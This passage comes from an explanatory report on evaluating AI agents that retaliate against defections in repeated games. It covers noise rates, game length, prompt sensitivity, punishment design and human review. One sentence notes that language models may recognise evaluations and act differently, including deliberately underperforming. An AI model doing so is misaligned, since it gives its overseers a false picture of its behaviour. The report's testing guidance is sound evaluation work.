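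Developers need to report the number of trials alongside the result. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report zero or near-zero failure rates and found that their counts mean different things. One company counts tasks, each attempted 30 times, while another counts challenges, each attempted 5 to 30 times. A reported 0% may also be rounded down from a rate such as 0.4%, which would mean 40 misfires per agent in 10,000 rounds.

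Running more trials of the same kind soon becomes impractical when misfires are very rare. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a bad response, then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast how the model will behave across up to 1,000 times as many prompts. A developer could do the same with game histories in place of prompts, although the published forecasts concern behaviour such as giving dangerous chemical advice, not retaliation.

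### Varying the noise and the length of the game

A single accident after 50 peaceful rounds is the easiest kind to forgive. In use, a second accident may happen before the first dispute ends, so the developer should also run long games with random errors at several rates, such as 0, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10%. GS and colleagues vary the rates of perception errors and action errors separately, and they approve an agent only for the combinations of rates where the upper limit on its failure rate is acceptable.

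Results at one noise level don't reliably predict results at another. For example, cooperation between Mahadew and Shock's intention-reading agents collapsed between 10% and 15% noise. Zero noise can be a special case. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) simulated competition among four standard strategies at different payoff scales. With any positive error rate, constant defection became steadily more common as payoffs increased. Without errors, its share first fell from 31.9% to 27.3%, because defectors could exploit the delay before retaliation only once.

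Short games hide the problem because few accidents happen in them and disputes have little time to develop. At 0.1% noise, a developer would need about 50 ten-round games to see one accident. Liu and colleagues note that most earlier studies of language models in repeated games used no more than ten rounds. They tested seven models on four games, for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models were shown. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it was shown the last two rounds and 20.6% when it was shown the last 80. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

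The researchers suggest that one stray defection triggers retaliation, and that the record of this exchange stays in the prompt and triggers more. They did not test this by injecting defections, but when they replaced the visible history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, cooperation recovered substantially, so prompt length was not the main cause of the decline. A test game should therefore last well beyond the number of rounds the agent can remember.

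### The same agent with a different prompt

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tested whether superficial changes to a prompt affect cooperation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The researchers wrote one persona (a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff) as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. They also described the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms, and presented the history as a table or a story, with or without summary statistics. They ran each condition 30 times.

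Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was written as a paragraph and in 23.0% when it was a bulleted list. The next table shows the largest percentage-point difference that each type of change made between two copies of a model. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Layout of the persona | Description of the game | Format of the history |
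|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0* | 13.8* |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0* |

A developer who tests an agent only against copies of itself could wrongly conclude that a change is harmless. Changing GPT-5.2's persona from a paragraph to a table altered its cooperation by 1.2 points when it played a copy, but by an average of 58.9 points against four scripted opponents.

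These experiments measured cooperation without injecting accidents, so they don't show how much a prompt changes the false alarm rate. But a prompt change that nearly eliminates cooperation could easily alter how an agent responds to an accident. The developer should repeat the test with every persona, description and history format planned for use, report the worst result as well as the average, and test again whenever the prompt changes.

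Testing every combination of three personas, three descriptions and four history formats takes 10,800 trials, at 300 for each of the 36 combinations, and that covers only one type of accident and one partner. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same project, recommends starting with the features most relevant to the claim and trying several versions of each on several families of models. The paper gives memory format low priority for claims about stable cooperation, but it deserves more attention in a punishment test because the history contains the agent's evidence about whether a defection was an accident.

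The test software can also cause accidents. In the ten-round games, if a model twice gave a reply that the program couldn't interpret, the program recorded a defection. In a punishment test, that would add an unplanned accident, so the developer should log such cases separately.

Language models might also recognise the test and be more forgiving than they otherwise would, just as Kaur notes that they can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. Forcing the defection in a different round each time makes the test harder to spot.

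### Choosing what to change

A high false alarm rate calls for a higher threshold, so that the agent punishes only on stronger evidence. If false alarms are rare but each causes a large loss, the punishment is too severe or too long, or the agent forgives too seldom. If other agents gain from disguised defections, the agent has become too lenient. After each change, the developer has to repeat all four measures.

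| Design choice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Au and Nau's hand-written program, which waited for repeated violations, did well in a tournament with 10% noise. Lerer and Peysakhovich's threshold worked between learned policies, but they added no accidents. |
| Severity | Fines slightly larger than the gain from theft stopped learning agents from stealing coins. Those experiments added no accidents either. |
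| Length of punishment | In noisy games between people, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that two rounds of punishment after two defections earned more than grim trigger. |
| Forgiveness rate | Noisy tournaments and population simulations tested this most thoroughly, mainly with simple strategies. |
| Pause or human review before a severe sanction | None. This is only a proposal. |

Pausing before punishing would give the agent time to collect more evidence, and even one more move by the partner can show whether a first defection was probably an accident. But delay weakens deterrence. A single retaliation in the next round deters a one-off defection if the discount factor γ is at least 0.67. If the retaliation comes a round later, γ must be at least 0.82. An agent could avoid most of this loss of deterrence by responding mildly at once and delaying only the severe sanction.

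Human review is practical only if alarms are rare. At a 1% false alarm rate, the two data-swapping companies would have to review a mistaken sanction about every two days, in addition to the justified ones. Reviewers also need information that the agent lacks, such as the other company's disk log. In Payne's nuclear simulation, the record could label accidents as deceptions, and a reviewer who saw only a record like that would probably approve the retaliation.
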